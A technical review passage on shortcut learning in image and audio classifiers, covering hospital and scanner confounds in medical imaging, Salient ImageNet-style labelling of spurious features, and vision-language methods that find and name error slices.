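When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When they were unequal, it did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana, as one would expect if it used the hospital as a shortcut. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

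Another network, trained to recognise the hospital, correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Relevance maps for this network highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right. The tokens can therefore reveal the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have used them.

COVID-19 detectors are a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained detectors the way many groups had, with positive images from a collection of journal figures and web pages and negative images from NIH. In an Allen School article (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", because a network can separate the classes just by recognising the source of each image.

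The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on data from elsewhere, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler networks and stricter labels did not eliminate the drop in performance.

These tests on outside data pointed to a shortcut, and explanation methods helped identify the cues. Relevance maps highlighted the diaphragm, the image corners and the letters that mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative model to make negative images look positive and vice versa. The model changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a sign of disease, but also the letters and the brightness of the image borders.

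To check that the detector relied on the letters, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they don't estimate the average effect.

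DeGrave and colleagues also warned that some cues work across hospitals, including the patient's position and whether the X-rays passed through the body front to back or back to front. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the performance that remained on outside data. In the Allen School article, DeGrave says that clinical use of these detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent".

Text printed on medical images can become a cue before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used an attribution method to trace which pixels made pairs of COVID-19 images similar according to PubMedCLIP, a pre-trained model that represents medical images. Much of the similarity came from text printed on both images.

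In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of a network that responds to such text. Their network had 144 attention heads, components that control which parts of an image contribute to the next layer. One head focused on the top left corner, where text often appears, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers replaced the text with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% in those images and hardly changed in the others.

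However, removing the head from a diagnostic classifier changed only 5% of its predictions, and no more often for the affected images than for the rest. Removing three such heads also had no specific effect. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. Another explanation is that the diagnosis does not depend on the text. The experiments could not settle this because neither removed the text from the images and checked whether the diagnosis changed. The head's bias toward corners also developed during training on ordinary photographs, before the network saw any X-rays, so it did not come from a correlation between text and disease.

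### Changes to the whole image

Zech and colleagues found a cue that affected the whole image within a single hospital, Mount Sinai. The emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the inversion only when they went through the images by hand.

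Researchers can test for a suspected global cue by training a detector for it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to detect particular differences between images, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate the positive and negative images in a COVID-19 dataset, a classifier could use that cue as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test examines only the data, so it doesn't show whether a particular classifier uses the cue, and it covers only the cues that researchers thought to test.

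Global cues can be hard to tell from local ones. Pedersen and colleagues compared two makes of scanner in PadChest, a Spanish dataset. Classifiers attached to the early stages of the network showed sudden rises in confidence, a pattern that earlier experiments had linked to noise spread across the image. But images from one scanner also had an "R" in the corner, and the test set contained only four pneumothorax cases from that scanner, so the researchers could not determine which cue was responsible.

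### Traces that no reader sees

The networks that Zech and colleagues trained could still have identified the hospital if the metal tokens had been removed. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 regions were each sufficient on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in scanning, processing or file compression may be responsible. If each image's hospital is recorded, an analyst can still fit a CAV using images from one hospital and images from others, but can't confirm what the CAV represents by looking at the images.

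*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech et al., 2019) exposed this kind of shortcut in a classifier trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. The classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Similar classifiers identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. To find out how much of the fracture result came from such information, the researchers matched patients with fractures to similar patients without them in the test set.

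| How the researchers chose patients without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With all the variables matched, the classifier did no better than guessing. Together, these variables explained its success, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem. The shortcut could also mislead a radiologist who already knows that a patient fell, because the score may partly reflect the same fall but look like independent evidence.

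The classifier may have had little chance to learn what a fracture looks like, because only 572 of its training images showed one and its input was just ten summary numbers per image, produced by a network trained on everyday photographs. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to an Australian model, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although fewer variables were available for matching. That model was trained on more fractures and took a detailed crop of the hip joint as input.

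Pathology has a similar problem. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours vary with the stain and how long it is applied. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Networks identified which hospital had supplied a slide with average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. Average AUCs were still above 0.85 after the colours were standardised. Standardising left some colour differences between hospitals and barely reduced differences in texture, so the networks could have used either to identify the hospital.

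Howard and colleagues then compared two ways of testing networks that predict properties of a tumour or patient, such as genetic mutations. Ordinary testing lets slides from the same hospital appear in both the training and the test data. When the researchers instead put all of each hospital's slides in one or the other, the AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across 58 properties. Of the 56 properties that had seemed predictable, 20 no longer seemed so. Some of this drop may have come from unfamiliar slides being harder to classify rather than from the loss of a shortcut.

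A network trained on a medical task can still encode which hospital an image came from. *Biased data, biased AI* used the internal features of two networks to identify which of more than 140 institutions each slide came from. Accuracy was 70% with features from a network trained on non-medical images, and more than 86% with features from a network of the same architecture trained to classify cancers.

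Larger models still have this problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large pre-trained pathology models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more by centre than by biology. This alone shows only that the centre can be decoded from the models' features, but when the testers deliberately made centre and diagnosis correlate, greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors.

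## Which spurious features do ImageNet classifiers use, and how did crowdworkers label them?

In most of the medical cases, somebody suspected a cue before anyone tested for it, which is hard to do for all thousand classes of ImageNet. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) instead started from the network, picking out the units that contribute most to each class and paying crowdworkers to judge what those units respond to. They counted a feature as core only if it is always part of the object.

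### How the labelling worked

Singla and Feizi used a robust network, which means one that had learned from images altered slightly to fool it. Robust networks are less accurate than standard ones, but their units more often respond to patterns that people can recognise. The last layer before the class scores had 2,048 units, far too many to inspect for every class, so the researchers ranked them:

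importance of unit j for class i = (mean activation of j) × (weight of j in the score for i)

A class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a unit's mean activation times its weight for class i is its average contribution to that class's score. The mean covers the training images that the network assigns to class i. An earlier method looked for units linked to the network's mistakes, but it misses any cue that gives the right answer on every training image.

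Singla and Feizi took the top five units for each class and showed each one to five Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw the five images that activated the unit most, with heatmaps of where it responded. They also saw copies of the images altered to activate the unit even more, which helps when a heatmap covers several things. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image made clear that the unit responded to the wires. The workers said whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi counted the unit as spurious for that class if at least three of the five workers chose either a separate object or the background.

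The first round covered 232 classes, including those that existing models classified best and worst. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes. Over all 1,000 classes, 630 of 5,000 pairs were spurious. At least one of the five units was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15 classes, including "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

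The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. One unit that probably responds to mountains counted as core for "volcano" and "valley" but as spurious for "ski" and "marmot". Some units must appear in more than one pair, because the 5,000 pairs come from only 2,048 units.

### From heatmaps to a test of reliance

Five images per unit are too few to test a classifier, so Singla and colleagues checked whether each label held for more images. For every pair, they took the 260 training images of the class that activated the unit most. They showed workers the heatmaps for 15 of these, including the five with the weakest activations, and asked whether all of them highlighted the same thing. Most workers said yes for 96.5% of the core pairs and 86.8% of the spurious pairs. So for about one spurious pair in eight, the heatmaps do not reliably show where the cue is. The check tests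 only whether the heatmaps are consistent, not whether the first workers were right to call the unit core or spurious.

Each heatmap then serves as a mask m, with values from 0 to 1, that controls where to add random noise z to an image x:

x* = x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. If a classifier ignores a region, noise there should make little difference. Singla and Feizi chose noise over black patches because standard classifiers have not learned to handle black patches, and that alone could lower accuracy. They call accuracy with noise on the spurious regions "core accuracy", and accuracy with noise on the core regions "spurious accuracy". A good classifier has high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

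A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any one of the spurious features, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core feature, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit in the first round, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Across four standard models, noise in spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise in core regions.

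That comparison had two flaws, which Singla and colleagues later corrected. It measured the two accuracies on different images, and the core and spurious masks could overlap. The revised test uses the same images for both, widens the core mask to cover more of the object, and treats everything outside it as non-core. It also allows for the fact that some models tolerate noise better than others. With C for core accuracy, S for spurious accuracy and a for their average, the relative core sensitivity is

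RCS = (C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a))

The denominator is the largest possible gap between C and S for a given average. Among 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, so the transformers relied more on the surroundings. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably indicate this reliance. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by 0.37 points in ordinary accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. But the revised test no longer uses the spurious labels, so it measures reliance on anything outside the core mask, including harmless context and any part of the object that the mask misses.

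### Training with noise around the object

Singla and colleagues also used the masks to train networks, in a method they call core risk minimisation. It keeps the usual training loss but adds noise everywhere outside the core mask c:

minimise over θ: average loss of the model θ on x + z ⊙ (1 − c)

When no mask is available, the method sets c to 1 everywhere and reduces to standard training. This matters for a class such as "matchstick", where a bright flame can hide the match but is still good evidence that one is present.

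Constant noise lowered accuracy on clean images, so the researchers left it out of randomly chosen batches. They also tried penalizing how strongly the loss responds to pixels outside the mask. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.624 |
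| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.692 |
| Penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.633 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.759 |

The combination raised core accuracy by almost 12 points without reducing ordinary accuracy. However, the test adds the same kind of noise as training did, to roughly the same regions, so some of the gain may come from the network becoming robust to noise around the object rather than relying more on the object itself. The fall in spurious accuracy is better evidence of a real change, but it is about as large as the variation between runs.

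### Sorting ordinary photographs

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, avoided noise altogether. They used the labelled units to sort the images within each class by how strongly its spurious cues appear:

spuriosity of x = average over the spurious units i of (r(i, x) − μ(i)) / s(i)

Here r(i, x) is the activation of unit i on image x, and μ(i) and s(i) are the mean and standard deviation of that unit's activation over the class. Otters in water rank near the top of their class and otters on land near the bottom. The "spurious gap" is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test images in each class minus the accuracy on the ten lowest. All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-ranked images.

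The units all came from a single robust network, which raises doubts about the approach because people mostly use standard networks. Wang and colleagues address this well by comparing the gaps of different models class by class. They found an average correlation of 0.69, so models tend to depend on the cues in the same classes. They conclude that the training data matter much more than the training method. Still, the rankings can only reveal cues that the robust network has a unit for.

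The noise test and the rankings give conflicting results for CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of all the models in the noise test. On ordinary photographs, CLIP did better on low-ranked images than its accuracy on high-ranked images would predict. The results on photographs are probably a better guide to how a model behaves in use, because adding patches of noise makes an image unusual.

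The rankings can also be used to correct models with little compute. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. This resembles the deep feature reweighting of Kirichenko and colleagues, but needs no group labels. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images did not close the gap.

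In 15.7% of the classes, models did better when the cue was absent. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 percentage points lower on the high-ranked images, which often show a whole car. When they do, a model that predicts one of ImageNet's car classes is arguably correct, and the problem is the label. In the five classes where accuracy fell most on high-ranked images, 80% of those test images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

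### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Another weakness of single units is that several of a class's top five may respond to the same thing. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that four of the five units for "groom" picked out nearly the same pictures. Yet the workers had labelled three of these units spurious and one core, mostly by votes of three to two.

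Neuhaus and colleagues replaced units with principal components, which are combinations of units. For each class, they multiplied every activation by its weight in the class score and found the directions in which these products vary most among the class's training images. The directions are at right angles to each other, so they overlap less than single units do. They also split the class score into parts:

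score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

where α₁(x) is the contribution of the first component to the score of image x, and so on.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers altered a plain grey image to increase that component's contribution. They did this for the 128 components with the most variation in each class and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. One researcher then inspected these ten, along with training images and heatmaps, and marked a component as spurious only if its generated image mainly showed something other than the object. This took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then removed doubtful cases, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

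Neuhaus and colleagues found fewer pairs than the 630 in Salient ImageNet because their standard was stricter. They looked for harmful cues, meaning cues that are enough on their own to make the classifier predict the class. They confirmed this with real photographs. The robust network and three standard ones classified pictures of bird feeders with no hummingbird as "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was an available class. A feeder was fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images, so a cue can cause errors without being in most of the pictures.

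A class without a spurious unit in Salient ImageNet, such as "hummingbird", may still have a shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set from 100 of their spurious features, each from a different class, and Salient ImageNet has no spurious unit for 46 of those classes. One is "tench", although most of its pictures include anglers. Singla and Feizi had suspected that such classes might have shortcuts, because they found more spurious units at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three.

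The test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of the 100 features, all showing the feature without the object. A classifier's score is an AUC, the chance that it gives the class a higher probability on a real image of the class than on an image with only the feature. A classifier that doesn't rely on the feature should score 1.

Neuhaus and colleagues also proposed a correction called SpuFix, which needs no retraining. It subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever that contribution is positive:

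corrected score(x) = score(x) − sum over spurious components l of max(αₗ(x), 0)

This removes one direction's effect on one class, whereas pruning deletes whole units. To apply the fix to another classifier, the researchers look for the direction in its features that best tracks the original component over the class's training images.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
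|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Larger collections | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The fix worked best on the network that supplied the components, where it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On most other models the gain was small. Because the components had also helped to select the test images, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 30 more images of feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without using the components. The robust network gave the spurious answer for 21 of these before the fix and 7 after.

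Adding ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, to the training data helped more than the fix did. It has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, which may teach a network to tell them apart from flagpoles and hummingbirds. But a network with a high AUC can still rely on a shortcut. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both datasets had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but still classified more than 70% of the images that showed only handwriting as quills. These error rates don't apply to all photographs of handwriting, because the researchers included only images that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified.

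### When evidence outside the object is legitimate

The workers judged whether a feature was part of the object, not whether a classifier should use it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) show how much this difference matters in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, using a method that needs neither a robust network nor crowdworkers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, 196 in this case. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. They then divided the largest fall outside the box drawn around the object by the largest fall inside it.

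For a standard transformer, this ratio was highest for "space bar" (5.0), "puck" (3.8) and "ping-pong ball" (3.4), counting only images that all the tested models classified correctly. The workers had also judged all five units for "space bar" to be spurious, so two very different methods led to the same conclusion about where the evidence lies. But the keys around a space bar are reasonable evidence that there is one, and ImageNet has a separate class, "typewriter keyboard", with almost identical pictures. A puck or a ping-pong ball may be too small in the image for the network to detect, which leaves only the players and the surroundings as evidence, and better training on the same images would not solve that.

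Kang and colleagues also compared three transformers with the same architecture. The average ratio was 0.35 for the one trained without labels, using DINO, 0.64 for the one trained on labels, and 0.68 for the one trained to fill in missing parts of images. The training method therefore matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest, although the same few classes were worst for all three.

All of these methods also look for cues with a specific location in the image. Singla and Feizi concede that their method may miss cues without one, such as a person's gender.

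### Newer models

The cues that these studies found also affect models trained on both images and text. Salient ImageNet and Neuhaus et al. both identified the water jet as a spurious feature of "fireboat". *Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) ranked the attributes that a vision-language model used to recognise a fireboat, and "sea" and "lake" were among the top three. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the water jet as a test case, and identifies it with a unit of a sparse autoencoder. That experiment removed fireboats without a jet from the training data, so it doesn't measure how much an ordinary model relies on the jet.

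*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches for photographs that lead a vision-language model to report an object that isn't there. It found more than 950,000 such images across three models and 380 kinds of object. Fine-tuning one of the models on images of this kind reduced the errors.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, on the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet. Another language model proposed the possible spurious cues. A small version of Qwen3.5, released in 2026, recognised the object in 97.0% of images with the strongest cue and 83.3% without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it in 18.8% of images with the cue and 1.9% without. The older GPT-4o-mini made fewer false reports, 5.2% with the cue and 0.2% without, but its recognition also dropped without the cue, from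 95.7% to 83.8%.

These averages are probably somewhat too high, because Hosseini and colleagues chose the cue with the largest gap for each class, but a comparison with random rankings suggests that chance does not explain the effect. The tested models were small or inexpensive, so larger current models may do better.

Warning a model about a cue only partly worked. When Hosseini and colleagues named the strongest cue in the prompt, the older Qwen2-VL's rate of false reports on images with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but the gap in recognising objects that were present grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points.

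## Can vision-language models name what a classifier's errors have in common?

The ImageNet studies relied on people to recognise what a unit or component responds to. Vision-language models can do part of this work because they can match a set of images with a description. Most methods apply these models to a classifier's mistakes. The methods search for error slices, which are coherent subsets of the data on which the classifier makes unusually many errors, and try to describe each slice in words, such as "waterbirds in a forest".

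*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) distinguishes "slice-then-tag" methods, which group the errors and then describe each group, from "tag-then-slice" methods, which start with descriptions and test which of them pick out many errors. Both usually depend on a model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space. The embedding of a duck photograph should lie close to that of the phrase "a photo of a duck".

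### Grouping the errors first

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, embed every validation image in the shared space and fit a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from a fixed number of overlapping groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that maximise

sum over images i of log [ sum over groups j of P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

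where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. If γ were zero, the groups would depend only on what the images look like. A larger γ favours groups in which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake, such as calling landbirds waterbirds.

To name a group, Domino ranks a list of thousands of phrases by

score(t) = t · (average embedding of the group − average embedding of its most common class)

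where t is the embedding of the phrase. Without the subtraction, the best match for a group of misclassified birds would probably be "bird". With it, the score favours whatever sets the group apart from other birds, such as a beach.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known slice, using data that included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the slices by making a subclass rare, corrupting its labels or building in a correlation. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs with a built-in correlation, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 41.0% of cases and in the top ten in 55.4%.

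Slices caused by a correlation matter most for shortcuts. On these slices, a much simpler method that only sorted the images by true label and prediction found the right photographs more often than Domino's mixture model did. This may be because a strong spurious correlation causes most of the errors of a given type, which leaves little to cluster.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single direction per class instead of groups. They train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images that the network got right from those it got wrong. The resulting direction, w, resembles a CAV, but it separates successes from failures and needs no concept in advance. To find words for it, they compare a specific caption c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", with a generic one r, such as "a photo of a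 person":

score(c) = w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

If w points toward the successes, the lowest-scoring captions describe the hardest images. The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out images shows how consistent the errors are, because errors with nothing in common would be hard to separate from the successes.

Jain and colleagues trained a network to judge age on a version of CelebA in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. On ImageNet, the direction for "tench", a kind of fish, corresponded to the presence of anglers in the photos.

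The method also helped reveal a possible shortcut in chest X-rays. Among images without fluid around the lungs, those it flagged were blurrier and darker. About 60% of them had been taken front to back, compared with 38% of the whole class. Back-to-front X-rays are usually clearer, but the patient has to be well enough to stand, so a network could use the position as a sign of illness. The researchers, not the method, linked the blur to the position. The method finds only the most prominent failure in each class.

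### Proposing the words first

Chen and colleagues object that an embedding space such as CLIP's mixes many attributes, so a cluster may not match anything a person would recognise. They cite earlier research in which slice-then-tag methods produced descriptions such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". A method that starts with words avoids clusters that nobody can describe.

Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, begins with the validation images of one class that the classifier got wrong. A captioning model describes each image, and a keyword extractor collects the words and phrases that recur. CLIP then scores each keyword a:

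s(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's embedding and the embeddings of the images.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 waterbird photographs right and 20 wrong. The word "forest" appears in the captions of 12 errors (60%) and 5 successes (5%), while "bird" appears in 19 and 95 (95% of each). Counting words is therefore enough to make "forest" suspicious and rule out "bird". The CLIP score makes the same comparison without depending on which words the captioning model chose. If "forest" has an average similarity of 0.24 to the errors and 0.21 to the successes, its score is the difference, 0.03. If "bird" averages 0.26 for both, its score is zero.

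For a real Waterbirds classifier, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, "forest" 2.27 and "bird" −0.09. (These values must be on a larger scale, because two average cosines cannot differ by more than 2.) The keyword describes the opposite of the cue the classifier relies on. This classifier fails on waterbirds in forests because the water is missing. Similarly, a CelebA classifier associates blond hair with women, so the keyword for the blond faces it gets wrong is "man".

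HiBug2 covers more combinations of attributes. A multimodal version of GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by contrasting pairs of images from the dataset. It then gives every image one tag per attribute, such as "background clutter: high". A search algorithm checks combinations of tags that have at least ten images, and reports a combination as an error slice if accuracy on its images is more than 20 points below overall accuracy. HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for a small network that distinguished five kinds of bear.

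Some of these slices probably arose by chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, the probability that it gets five or fewer of ten random images right is about 5%, so roughly one in twenty ten-image combinations would qualify without any real problem. But the slices were useful for choosing extra training data. When Chen and colleagues added images from the worst slices, the bear classifier's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they added randomly chosen images.

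*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses existing text such as radiology reports. It maps the classifier's own internal features into a shared image-text space and subtracts the average for a class's errors from the average for its successes. It retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match this difference, and a language model turns them into hypotheses. *LADDER* then checks whether the error rate is at least 10% higher among images that don't match the hypothesis. For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, the cue that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found by reviewing errors.

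### Why a suspicious word does not prove reliance

A high keyword score does not show that the classifier uses what the word describes, and the same is true of the concepts that MONET finds among a classifier's errors. Birds in forests may be partly hidden by branches or photographed in poor light. Either could cause errors that give "forest" a high score, even if the classifier ignored the background.

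The misclassified images may also be rare in the training data. Jain and colleagues took 20 broad categories and removed many training images of one subclass from each, for example beavers from "aquatic mammals". In 80% of the categories, their method chose the rare subclass as the caption for the hardest images, although they had not planted a spurious feature. Wrong labels can also cause the errors. When Kim and colleagues applied Bias-to-Text to ImageNet, the keyword "bee" led them to pictures of bees labelled as flies.

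Kim and colleagues support their keyword score by reporting that it has a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy on images that match the keyword. But they measure accuracy with an AUC, which shows how well CLIP similarity to the keyword separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The keyword score is a difference between averages of the same similarities, so the score and the AUC would tend to be correlated even if CLIP matched the word to the wrong images. A comparison with a classifier trained by Group DRO is better evidence. For that classifier, "man" was no longer a keyword for blond faces, and the score of "seagull" for landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85.

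Like any method that starts from errors, Bias-to-Text also misses shortcuts that cause no errors in the validation data. This can happen when every waterbird in that data is on water.

### How well the methods find known slices

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on datasets with known spurious correlations. The table gives precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. NICO++ contains images of objects in different contexts, and the table uses a version with a 90% spurious correlation.

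| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure directions | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | Not reported |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Domino's perfect result on Waterbirds is weak evidence of how it will do on a harder dataset. The ranking also depends on who runs the comparison, since Ghosh and colleagues reported that LADDER beat Domino in all their experiments. Precision at 10 measures whether a method collects the right images, but a method can do that and still misname them.

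### Object detectors, multimodal language models and sound

GH-ESD, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, extends the approach to object detection and segmentation, where a network can find nine cars in a picture and miss the tenth. A language model proposes likely difficulties, and captions of image regions suggest others. A vision-language model then judges how well each object fits a hypothesis such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". From the raw scores that this model gives to the answers "yes" and "no", the method calculates

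match = exp(yes) / [exp(yes) + exp(no)]

It keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as images match it more closely. "A dumpster that looks like a truck" passed this test, while "very distant cars" failed because the trend was inconsistent.

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 12,000 images with slices defined by experts. On the benchmark's detection tasks, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's 102 slices to be related to a known slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. This suggests that searching through tag combinations produces many irrelevant slices. Real data would be harder, because the benchmark replaces every prediction outside the known slices with the correct answer.

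Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, while those drawn from the data scored only 0.21. Many of the known slices involve general difficulties such as occlusion, which are easy to guess in advance. A spurious feature specific to one dataset may be much harder to guess, so these results may overstate how well the method would find shortcuts.

SpurLens, the method that Hosseini and colleagues used to test multimodal language models, starts from possible cues, so it doesn't need a set of errors. GPT-4 lists objects that often appear with a target, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Filters then remove parts of the target and anything hard to detect, such as sunlight, from the list. An object detector ranks the images by how clearly they show each cue, and the model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target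 is present. A cue's gap is like Wang and colleagues' spurious gap, but compares the share of "yes" answers on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images. Hosseini and colleagues calculate it separately for images with and without the target. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of images with the strongest cue and 67.6% without it. However, the cue may not explain the whole gap, because photographs of hydrants in warehouses may differ from street scenes in more than the road.

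*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies the idea to sound. The method masks short segments of a recording to find those that most affect the classifier's output, then silences everything except roughly the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model condenses each model's descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts, and the method keeps concepts shared by at least three of the six models.

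The researchers trained five classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of them learned the shortcut, as shown by a significant drop in recall on clips without the second sound. Recall for liquid sounds, which had occurred with female speech, fell from 0.847 to 0.579. The pipeline clearly named three of the four shortcuts: "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". It described the fourth, wind behind birdsong, only as "continuous sound". It gave no false alarm for the fifth classifier, which had not learned to use the sound of a clock to recognise dogs.

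These descriptions come closer to showing what the classifier relies on than captions of its errors do, because the pipeline selects segments that change the classifier's output. The names can still be wrong, since voting across models removes isolated mistakes but not shared ones. Three of the six models agreed on "explosion" for applause, and four agreed on "sneezing" for a small dog. The vote also discarded the best answer for the birds, because only one model named the wind.

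### What the naming model misses

The naming model can rely on shortcuts too. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on web data may reflect social biases, which may make a method more likely to miss errors on some groups of people. They also worry that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security. Hosseini and colleagues found spurious biases in the image encoders of multimodal models even without the language part, and acknowledge that their object detector may also have some. To check the detector, they asked people whether the cue was present in the top-ranked images and absent from the bottom-ranked ones. The people agreed with the detector in 93% of cases on COCO and 90% on ImageNet.

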